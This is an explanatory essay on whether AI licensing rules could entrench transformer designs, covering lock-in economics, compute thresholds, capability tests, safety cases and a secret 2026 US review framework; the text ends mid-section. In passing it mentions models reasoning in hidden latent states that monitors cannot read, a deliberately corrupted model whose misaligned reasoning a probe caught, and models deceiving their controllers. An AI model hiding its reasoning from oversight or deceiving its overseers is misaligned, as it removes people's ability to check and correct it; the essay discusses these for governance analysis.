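# Could AI licensing rules lock in current architectures and block safer designs?

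## What AI licensing, model architecture and lock-in mean

AI licensing requires developers to get permission from an authority before training, releasing or using an AI model. Most of today's leading models share one basic design, the transformer, and the people who write rules and tests for AI have based their idea of a powerful model on it. If a developer submits a powerful model with a different design, their tests may not run on it, and the usual arguments for a model's safety may refer to parts it lacks. Reviewers could approve the model, refuse it, or delay it until they learn how to judge it. If they mostly refuse or delay such models, licensing may keep the transformer in place even where a different design would be easier to understand or control.

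Some developers already use unfamiliar designs. In August 2026 the start-up Accelerated Understanding launched a model of physical processes that does not use the transformer, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026). Its founders, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, built it on neural operators, a technique for predicting how physical quantities change across space and time. The company says the model can take five trillion units of data in a single prompt, about five million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google usually take. The company wants to apply it to chip design and extreme weather. Writing text is not the model's main purpose, so written test questions would be of little use in examining it.

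### Transformers and other designs

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and during training an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. The network's architecture is how its parts are arranged and how information passes through them. The transformer is an architecture distinguished by a mechanism called attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that attention helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that determine what a sentence means.

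Training starts with prediction. The model works through an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) billions or trillions of times. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists two further stages: fine-tuning on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and an alignment stage that adjusts the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. Writing is then prediction in a loop. The model adds one token, takes the lengthened text as its new input and predicts again, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In symbols:

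hₜ = F(E(x₁), …, E(xₜ)), and p(xₜ₊₁) = Softmax(W hₜ)

Here E turns each token x into a list of numbers. The network F turns all the tokens so far into another list, hₜ, which is the model's internal state. W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, in text called visible reasoning or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean, and readers could see from its text why it chose that answer.

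A model can depart from this pattern in its internal structure, as the neural operators do. It can also keep the transformer's layers but generate text differently. Text diffusion models, many of which run on transformer networks, draft a whole passage and refine it over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. A third option is to keep the layers and change where the reasoning happens. In latent reasoning, which *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) sets out, the model does not turn hₜ into a token at each step. It feeds hₜ, or a version of it, back in as the next input and returns to text only for the answer. One such state can in principle hold several lines of thought at once. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this line of work as trading the readable chain of reasoning for efficiency.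 Some monitoring may still be possible, since the same paper cites an experiment in which a probe of a deliberately corrupted model's internal states detected misaligned reasoning even though the output looked fine. A new architecture may therefore be easier or harder to oversee than the old one, and much of the later argument depends on which kind a rule would keep out.

### Licences, thresholds, tests and safety cases

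The closest everyday model for AI licensing is the approval of airliners. An American manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to approve a design, and then needs a further approval to build copies of it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this general scheme approval regulation and consider three points at which it could stop an AI model: before training, before release of the weights, and before the developer offers access over the internet. Licensing can also be de facto, with no formal licence. If a ministry asks a company to wait until officials have finished their tests, and the company has government contracts to lose, it will probably wait. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in fields that include cyber, chemistry and biology, but such testing amounts to licensing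 only where somebody makes release depend on the results.

A rule of this kind must define which models it covers, and a compute threshold is the simplest way to do that. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can estimate that number before training begins. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold applies regardless of architecture, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) finds that frontier AI laws largely rely on the idea that bigger training runs are the path to more capable models. This need not hurt a new design, since one that reached the same capability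 with a tenth of the compute might fall below the threshold and not be covered by the rule.

Once licensing rules cover a model, reviewers want to know what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A capability evaluation might give the model a program with a planted security flaw and check whether it finds the flaw. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a one per cent chance of $500. The even chance is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model that always takes the sure money, or always the long shot, does worse because of its attitude to risk, not a lack of skill. To place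 a model on a scale for such a propensity, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using written instructions to shift its behaviour between levels from −3 to +3, and scoring the replies. This method requires a system that takes written instructions, which means a language model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that its model is safe to offer to the public because it cannot break into a bank's network. The evidence would be a series of failed attempts in tests, and the argument would have to explain why the tests would have revealed the skill if the model had it. Another developer might rely on staff who read the model's visible reasoning and stop it when it plans something harmful. The developer of a latent reasoner could not use that argument. Mark and Scher would require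 developers to make the case for release before development starts, which would be hard for any design without a track record.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Lock-in occurs when an established design persists because switching is costly, even where another design would be better. The theory comes from economics. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it, so a chance lead grows until everyone drives on the same side. Nobody can predict which side will win, the winning side may not be the better one, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse the result.

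A variant from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, is closer to the case of an immature but promising design. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces the figures in *Path Dependence*. Technique A is worth 10 units to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. They are equal after 30 adoptions each, and after 90 each, B is worth 31 and A only 19. But the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the second, and nobody ever tries B.

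Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can look ahead. If B is better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. The objection is sound, and the same figures can be used to calculate the subsidy required. If nobody has adopted either technique, B's owner must subsidize the first buyer by 6 units and each later buyer by a little less, for a total of 63 units before people would choose B without a subsidy. If A already has 90 adoptions, the total is about 380 units. An approval process that costs the newcomer more than the incumbent adds to the amount B's owner must spend, though a patient investor may still pay it. Puffert replies that investors often cannot know in time which technique will turn out to be better.

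The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributes its dominance to three conditions: typists' training had to match the machines, each new QWERTY typist or machine made the next more likely, and retraining typists was expensive although manufacturers could change their keys cheaply. David also held that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard, but the evidence for this is poor. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no support for the claim that QWERTY is inferior to the rival Dvorak layout, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, judges it a highly efficient solution to the problems of its day. Puffert accepts that the experiments David cited were dubious, but reports an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient.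 The case shows how a design can become fixed, but it is weak evidence of how much harm that does.

British coal wagons are a stronger example, and regulation played a part. The railways kept hauling small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although a historian Puffert cites estimated that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The savings would have come only after a large share of the wagons had been replaced, which made the change hard to coordinate. The law made it harder by requiring the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Parliament had designed those rules to protect the owners from the railways under conditions that had long since passed.

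### Forbidden, delayed or never funded

A rule can keep a design off the market in at least three ways. It can forbid the design outright, as a requirement that every model reason in readable text would do to latent reasoners. It can delay the design, because reviewers must first invent tests for it while transformers continue to gain users and improve. It can also deter investors, who may foresee a refusal or delay and put their money elsewhere, so that no application ever reaches a regulator. David noticed that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to, and expectations about regulators could work the same way.

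Some of these outcomes are easier to detect than others. A prohibition appears in the text of a rule, and a delay appears in the dates of applications and approvals. A design that nobody funded leaves almost no record, and the lack of funding may have causes other than licensing. The transformer's calculations suit the graphics chips the industry uses, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit attracted the tools, benchmarks and investment that then made the transformer look inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could leave text diffusion neglected even if it is a better way to generate text in the long run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise expects the current approach to keep a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. Anyone who blames licensing rules for the absence of rival designs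 therefore has to show what the rules add to a lock-in that the market may produce without them.

### How a rule can state its demand

Whether a licensing rule locks in an architecture depends largely on how the rule is written. For heating a new house, a prescriptive rule might require a gas boiler, while a performance-based rule might require that every room reach 18 degrees on a freezing day and let the builder choose how. A technology-neutral rule favours no kind of heating over another. Performance-based rules are usually neutral, but the test used to enforce them can favour one technology. If the inspector must measure the temperature with a thermometer clipped to a radiator, a house heated by warm air through ducts cannot pass because it has no radiator, even though the rule requires only warmth. An equivalence clause would solve this by letting the builder prove the warmth in another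 way. An AI law could have the same problem if its text covered only dangerous capabilities but its official test required a written chain of thought.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some critics argue that licensing would lock in current designs, even if lawmakers don't intend it. They say that definitions, tests and safety cases developed around transformers would make every other design require more time and money, and that some of the designs abandoned as a result would have been safer. Defenders of capability-based rules reply that a regulator assessing what a model can do has no reason to care how it works, and that developers remain free to build better designs.

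Others think rules should favour designs that people can inspect, rather than stay neutral. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already advises developers to prefer architectures that must reason in text, other things being equal, until interpretability methods (ways of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) offer similar insight. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for regular, externally verified information on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. On this view, it may be good for a rule to hold back an opaque design.

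The dispute is partly about values, but evidence can inform much of it. The text of current rules shows whether they name features of the transformer or only effects. Whether existing tests and safety cases work on other designs is a technical question, and the answer directly affects the claim that capability rules leave design open. Lock-in does little harm to safety unless a safer architecture is in prospect, which would make the critics' argument much more serious. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft, medical devices and headlights have all had to judge designs that their rules did not foresee, and there are records of which designs they refused and how long the others had to wait.

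## The argument that licensing would lock in current designs

Few people have argued at length that licensing would lock in an AI architecture. Most critics of licensing worry that it would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from smaller competitors, whatever those competitors build. This section therefore assembles the argument about architecture from those critics' objections, older writing on how regulators treat new products, and a few passages that do mention design.

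Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, makes this argument most directly in the National Law Review article *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025). Frazier lists how early rules will "inadvertently lock in current technological paradigms" among the things nobody yet knows about AI. Frazier writes that rules favouring "specific architectures" could hinder newer and safer approaches and stifle the experiments that lead to breakthroughs. Frazier was arguing for a moratorium on state AI laws, and names no AI rule that has had this effect.

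Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a British parliamentary group in January 2026 not to regulate research and development, because doing so leads to "regulatory capture by big tech", according to the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). (Regulatory capture is when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.) In the same session, he argued that large language models are far from animal or human intelligence, and that the field needs world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. The lock-in argument combines these two claims, but LeCun has not connected them and did not tell the group that regulation was holding world models back.

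### The older case against licensing

The general objections date from 2023, when OpenAI and others were proposing licences for the most powerful models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than that of a pen or a computer. A regulator that insists on a guarantee would therefore have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. This would give the few companies with full access a large advantage over everyone else. Licensing would add to that advantage, because a newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the best existing model. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development.

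Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, add that licensing could not be enforced for long. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they expected a similar fall in cost to put powerful language models within reach of too many people to police. They also feared that licensing would lead to a monoculture, in which thousands of applications depend on one model and share its security flaws. These two objections are in tension, since a licence that anyone can ignore would do little to concentrate the market, but they are compatible if licensing stops law-abiding start-ups and not criminals. Neither essay is about architecture. One could extend the monoculture argument to a weakness common to all transformers, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not do so.

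Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) better explains why a new design might suffer. Huber, an engineer and lawyer, observed that American regulators use different procedures for old and new risks. To restrict a familiar hazard, an agency must first show that it does harm. The maker of a new product must instead show that it is safe, and the agency may refuse permission simply because it does not know enough. For many products, neither safety nor danger has been established. The old ones stay on sale and the new ones never reach the market, even where a new one would have been safer. Legislators often choose a permission requirement because they want to avoid rigid rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin*, so the resulting rigidity may surprise them.

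Huber's account does not transfer directly to AI, because a new transformer would need a licence just as a new model of any other kind would. The double standard would return only if officials began treating transformers as the familiar hazard and everything else as the unknown one. Critics can point to six ways this might happen.

### How a neutral licence could favour the transformer

A licensing law has to define the models it covers, and its drafters will describe the ones they know. Frontier AI laws therefore rely on the idea that bigger training runs make better models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of Oxford explains why that assumption was convenient for regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials could see who was attempting one, predict roughly how capable the model would be, and focus on a few rich companies.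 If progress came from better algorithms, or from letting models reason for longer, the size of training runs would be the wrong thing for officials to monitor.

Caputo thought in early 2025 that this change was already under way, because the gains from pretraining (the prediction stage of training) seemed to be running out. That forecast now looks wrong, since pretraining improved faster in 2026 than in the years before, but the point about drafting still holds. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers first aimed at finished applications and then had to extend to general-purpose models. The new provisions also fitted badly once developers began to get better results by giving models more computation during use.

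An outdated definition can also exempt a new design, as a compute threshold may exempt an efficient one. Caputo's main fear was that dangerous models would escape regulation this way, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) likewise predicts that cheap models will come close to the performance of the largest. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the definition covers the new design and the rules require information its developer cannot supply, or if customers insist on an approved product and the developer has no way to get approval.

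Tests designed for language models could cause more trouble. Suppose a company builds a world model to guide laboratory robots. The model takes in camera images and a proposed movement, and predicts what the laboratory will look like afterwards. The licensing office's test for biological danger consists of 500 written questions, which the model cannot read. The office could record a score of zero, but this would be reckless, because the model might still guide a robot through a dangerous procedure. It could commission a new test in a simulated laboratory and make the company wait. Or it could refuse the licence because nobody knows what the model can do, which is the kind of refusal Huber describes. The company might attach a language model to translate the questions, but the score would then depend partly on the translator, and the licensed product would contain a transformer.

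Writing a replacement test is difficult. Caputo notes that many existing evaluations measure a model's abilities, often as benchmark scores, without establishing how those abilities lead to harm. An examiner who doesn't know the steps from ability to harm can't look for the same steps in the world model, and must first work out what the benchmark was meant to indicate.

A busy regulator will also want to avoid examining every model in full. Caputo suggests that officials could group models with similar size, risks or evaluation scores and monitor each group together. Officials could also let a developer name an already accepted model as a reference for the new one. A company that has enlarged an approved transformer would then report only the differences, while the maker of the world model would have no reference and would have to submit everything. American food law has long worked in a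 similar way. Huber describes a list of substances "generally recognized as safe", which were exempt from the screening of new additives because scientists already considered them harmless when the government asked in the late 1950s. Under such rules, a small change to a transformer requires much less regulatory work than a complete change of design, so a company that takes the easier route every year may never try the alternative.

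Reviewers' experience could also lock in current designs. An examiner who has studied thirty transformers knows which odd results are harmless, but would need an explanation for every odd result from the first model of another kind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that probably more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see large language models as lying on a continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes, who disagrees with them, adds that many accept in principle that the technology might change, but answer every other question as though it will not. If Byrnes is right about this majority, few specialists would be ready to assess a different kind of model, and examiners trained by the majority would probably know much more about transformers than about anything else. Examiners would also have reason to be cautious, because the public will blame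 them if a model they approved causes a disaster, whereas users who never get a better model will not know what they have missed.

Under a licensing system, the applicant usually pays for this extra work. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests. A manufacturer that expects to earn only $19 million from it will not submit it to the regulator, however safe it is. Such costs also favour products with large markets, because sales of a pesticide that kills many kinds of insect, from aphids to dung beetles, can cover the tests more easily than sales of one that kills a single pest. By the same logic, the developer of a narrow AI model that does one job in an understandable way might struggle to pay for a review that the developer of a general chatbot could afford.

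The first applicant with a new kind of model may also have to pay for tests that later applicants can use for free. Suppose three start-ups use the same new architecture, each expects to earn $10 million, and the tests for it cost $12 million to develop. The first to apply loses $2 million, while the other two make $10 million each. Together the companies would make $18 million, but each does better by waiting for another to go first. They could agree to share the cost, or the regulator could pay it. Otherwise, a design that is worth more than its tests cost may not be released.

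The remaining mechanism is the influence of established companies over standards. Howard observed that *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed licensing, had many authors with connections to OpenAI or Google. Such influence need not involve bad faith. A committee that writes tests for powerful models wants members who have tested such models, and most people with that experience work for the companies that build them. They will naturally propose methods that already run on their own systems. A company that might object because it uses a different architecture may not exist yet.

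### What three extra months cost

A licensing delay can change an investor's decision even if approval is certain. Suppose an AI model can sell for 12 months from the day its developer completes it, after which better models replace it. Time spent in review comes out of those 12 months. A familiar design that takes one month to review has 11 months of sales left. A new design that takes four months has only eight, so it must earn 37.5 per cent more per month to bring in the same total.

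Suppose the familiar model is certain to work and will earn $10 million a month, or $110 million in all. The new design will earn $15 million a month if it works and nothing if it fails, and both cost the same to develop. If each review took one month, the new design would earn $165 million if it worked, so an investor seeking the highest expected return would choose it whenever its chance of success was above two thirds. With a four-month review, it would earn only $120 million, and its chance of success would have to be above about 92 per cent. If the new design earned $13 million a month instead, the four-month review would lead the investor to reject it even if it were certain to work.

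The result depends heavily on how quickly models go out of date. If they went out of date after 6 months, the new design would lose 3 of 5 selling months, or 60 per cent. If they lasted two years, it would lose 13 per cent. The result also depends on whether investors will wait for later models, because reviewers who have spent four months on the first model of a new kind may need only one for the second. A company that plans four such models, each lasting 12 months before it goes out of date, would then lose 3 of 44 selling months, about 7 per cent, which a good design could easily make up.

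A time limit on reviews would also reduce how much time a new design could lose. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. If officials kept to 30 days for every model, no design could fall three months behind. With a 90-day limit, a new design whose review took the full 90 days would lose about 2 of 11 months to a familiar design whose review took one month. However, a limit may have little effect if a government can ask a company to hold back its model for longer.

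### The complaint about the unpublished American framework

That order also gave critics their best current evidence about established companies. Officials finished the framework for the reviews in August 2026 and decided not to publish it. They invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to a meeting at the White House, but only a handful of companies attended the briefing, a source told Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that uninvited companies knew nothing about what the framework contained.

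On 9 September, 28 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. They wrote in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs". They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to it among the things the public did not know.

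Companies included in the discussions have an advantage because they can prepare for the review while they are still building a model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry concern that firms outside the discussions may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Even the written framework may not settle what a developer must do. In June, after the administration had withdrawn public access to one Anthropic model and OpenAI had limited another at the administration's request, the policy analyst Dean Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. When requirements are this unclear, regular contact with officials is a considerable advantage.

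Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan found disagreement about whether this helps their developers. These developers face fewer obstacles as they try to catch up, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has approved. A new architecture outside the definition could also avoid the framework's requirements, but customers might trust it less.

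The complaint is still weak evidence about architecture, which the signatories do not mention. Most open-weight developers build transformers, as do the companies at the White House meeting, so officials were dividing the industry by company, not by architecture. The framework may contain tests that only a language model can take, but outsiders cannot check.

The complaint would matter for architecture if unusual designs came mainly from outsiders, and there are some signs that they do. According to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders backed LeCun's work on world models until the company shifted its research laboratory toward shorter-term goals. LeCun now pursues that work at a separate company, AMI Labs. The neural-operator model from Accelerated Understanding also came from a start-up. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a large company could also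 develop a new architecture and use its access to officials to get it approved.

### Possible mechanisms of unknown size

Nobody has measured how strong these six mechanisms are in AI, so a sceptic can accept all of them and still doubt the conclusion. The American framework is new and secret, and there is no public list showing when models entered and left review. Frazier cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in legal risk for suppliers of polymers had a "large and negative impact" on innovation in medical implants. This is evidence that legal burdens can suppress new products, even when they fall on a company other than the inventor. However, the study concerns liability for harm, and the size of the effect cannot be applied to AI licences.

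LeCun's own account of the AI industry gives the sceptic some support. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he blamed the dominance of large language models on laboratories that hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so that none can risk doing anything different. His explanation did not involve licensing. If he is right, most of the lock-in would exist without licensing, and a modest extra delay might change few decisions. But the delay could also matter more than its length suggests, because a small obstacle could deter an investor who already sees little reason to leave the transformer.

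The size of the effect is therefore an empirical question, and it could be almost anything from minor to prohibitive. If review took four months for the first model of a new kind and one month for each later model, the delay would be a nuisance that a patient investor could absorb. If every model needed a year's review in a market where models last 12 months, each would be out of date by the time it could be sold.

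## The argument that rules about capabilities leave design open

Defenders of licensing argue that if the law restricts models only for what they can do, companies can build them however they like, and a company with a safer design doesn't need approval for the design itself. Their case rests on the point that an examiner can test a model's capabilities without knowing how it works. To find out whether a model can break into a bank, for example, the examiner can build a copy of the bank's network, put a marked file on a protected server and see whether the model reaches it. A transformer, a latent reasoner and a text diffusion model could all take this test, provided they can send commands to a computer.

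Tests of whether a model helps people make weapons can work the same way. An examiner might give 40 people with no training in biology a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a weapon, and let half of them use the model. If 3 of the 20 people without the model succeed and 12 of the 20 with it do, the model has raised the success rate from 15 to 60 per cent. The examiner does not need to know the model's architecture to measure this. The test would work even for the laboratory world model that could not read 500 written questions, because the participants would operate its robots. A defender of capability rules would say that the written questions were a bad test of a sound rule, and that the licensing office could replace them without changing the law.

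### The 2023 proposal and what followed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for general-purpose models that might severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert design a biological weapon or by deceiving the people meant to control them. It called for governments to act before release because such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a model is hard to control once in use and can spread quickly. Experts from industry, government and universities would write safety standards, and developers would report their work to regulators. If the risks became serious enough, developers would also need a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps to train one. The paper did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, for which this might have been too burdensome.

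To keep a licence, a developer would have to assess its model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability (how reliably it does what its user or developer intends). The results would place the model on one of four levels. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If testers found no severe risks but remained notably uncertain, the developer could release the model under close monitoring, with limits on who received the weights, for perhaps 12 months. If they found some dangerous uses alongside safe ones, the developer would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. A developer that could not reliably reduce a model's severe risks should not release it.

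The level for uncertain cases matters most for an unfamiliar architecture, because it avoids the problem Huber described, in which regulators refuse what they don't understand. A developer could sell a poorly understood model while officials monitored it for problems, although the limits on sharing weights would still hinder a company that wanted to publish them.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of the lock-in argument. They warned that premature rules could cause "ossification" and that regulation might burden research on AI safety itself. They also considered several ways to define the models their rules would cover, but found none fully satisfying. One was to list architectures, such as transformer-based language models. Another was to exempt any model likely to perform worse than one already shown to be harmless. But a new algorithm can make a small model surprisingly capable,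 so they noted that a new model might be risky merely because it differed from the harmless one. If the harmless model were a transformer, an official who followed that reasoning would exempt a slightly weaker transformer but examine an equally weak model of another kind.

Researchers later proposed ways to keep the rules adaptable. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure, and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. Its example of a specific rule is that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. Such a rule would exclude any design that developers make safe by other means. If officials turn principles into detailed rules while nearly every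 model they see is a transformer, those rules will probably describe how to make transformers safe.

Other proposals change how rules select the models they cover. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators to license developers whose models exceed set levels of both compute and performance on general intelligence benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would include a capable new design however little compute its developer used, but only if the benchmarks could be run on it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggested that the country may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would specify a result and leave the design to the developer. The report also listed ten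 gaps in British rules, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to halt a release.

### Compute selects the models and tests decide the restrictions

Trials with dozens of volunteers are too expensive to run on every new model, so many defenders favour a two-stage scheme, described in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. First, a compute threshold determines which models the developer must test for dangerous capabilities, and then the test results determine whether the model faces any restrictions.

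For example, two companies might each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations where the threshold is 10²⁶. Both know before training that they will have to run the tests. The restrictions on each model then depend on the test results, regardless of its architecture. The first company's model turns out to have no dangerous abilities, so the company releases it freely and has lost only the cost of testing. The second company's model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, so the company must restrict access to it.

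The threshold mainly saves money. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reported more than 200 models trained with at least 10²³ operations and no known models above 10²⁶. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, a threshold of 10²³ would have required over $200 million of testing, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have required none. Without any threshold, start-ups would have to pay to test models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and the article in Transformer says this would put many of them out of business. Small companies build some of the unusual designs, so a high threshold may protect the developers critics worry about.

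The threshold is also inaccurate, but its errors tend to favour efficient new designs. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms, including new architectures, have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, developers could match the capability of a 10²⁶ model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but a new architecture could bring the whole gain at once, before the formula had lowered the threshold enough. A design that does most of its computing while people use it could also stay below the threshold, since *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing thresholds count only the compute used in training.

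To stop dangerous models from falling outside the rules in these ways, versions of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also covered any model as capable as those above the threshold. The article in Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge". Such a rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to test a small model's capabilities before knowing whether the rule covers it.

### Why safety cases might suit new designs

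Once tests find a dangerous capability, someone must decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A regulator could publish a list of required precautions, but the list would reflect the models its writers knew. Many defenders of capability rules prefer safety cases, in which the developer chooses the argument and evidence, and the regulator judges whether they support the claim that the system is safe enough.

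Safety cases arose partly from dissatisfaction with design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally demonstrated safety by following specific rules about product design. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that this did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case must instead show that the system is safe. Compliance with a design standard may serve as evidence of this, but cannot replace the argument for it.

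Buhl and colleagues describe three arguments a developer could make that a system would not cause catastrophic harm: the system is not capable of it, safeguards would prevent it, or the system would not use its capabilities to cause it. The developer of a latent reasoner, who cannot offer visible reasoning as evidence, might still show that separate software blocks dangerous commands before they reach the internet. The maker of the laboratory world model might show that the laboratory stores no dangerous materials and that the robots cannot obtain any. That argument would hold only for that laboratory, so the maker would need a new argument before selling the model to a laboratory that stores viruses.

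Even when developers can choose how to argue that a system is safe, a new design is harder to defend, because the regulator initially assumes the system is unsafe and the developer has less published research to use as evidence against that assumption. The argument may also require a test that doesn't exist yet.

Reviewers also need more skill to judge an original argument than to check a list. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers at a British training centre for safe AI, calls for rethinking safety cases about alignment, using methods from industries that have used safety cases for longer. Published templates may help reviewers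 in the meantime, but could limit developers' freedom if reviewers come to expect them.

### Neutral wording with uneven effects

Critics can still object that a rule will be easier to satisfy with one architecture than with others, even if it mentions none. The 2023 proposal gives them some evidence. Its examples of controllability tests include checking whether a model invents facts, writes toxic text or refuses harmful requests. These tests make sense for a chatbot but not for a model that predicts camera images. Its methods for revealing hidden abilities include telling the model to think step by step and using another language model to write better prompts. An examiner with only these methods might miss a dangerous ability in a different kind of model.

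Anderljung and colleagues also wanted future tests to be standardised, automatic and cheap. Those are sensible aims for an office that must examine many models, but standardisation makes tests less flexible. A set of written questions is much cheaper to run than the bank test, though it can be used on fewer designs.

Defenders reply that these are faults in the tests, which officials can change more easily than a law. A regulator could keep the cheap test for language models and pay for a practical trial when a developer submits a different design. This reply is persuasive only if the regulator has the money and staff to arrange the trial quickly.

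Principles can also affect developers unevenly. Schuett and colleagues say their advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants. That is plausible for OpenAI or Google, but a start-up with 15 staff and an unusual design might prefer a precise rule, even a slightly unsuitable one, to a broad principle whose meaning it will learn only after spending its money. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

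### Equal treatment and credit for safety

A capability rule could be neutral between designs and still give nobody a reason to build a safer one. Two models that are equally good at planning a cyberattack cross the same threshold, even if engineers can explain every decision of one and almost nothing about the other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied also used capability thresholds, with security and deployment safeguards to follow as models approached them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a framework that would add limits on behaviour and other matters, on the grounds that a capability threshold alone will not stop an AI from running out of control.

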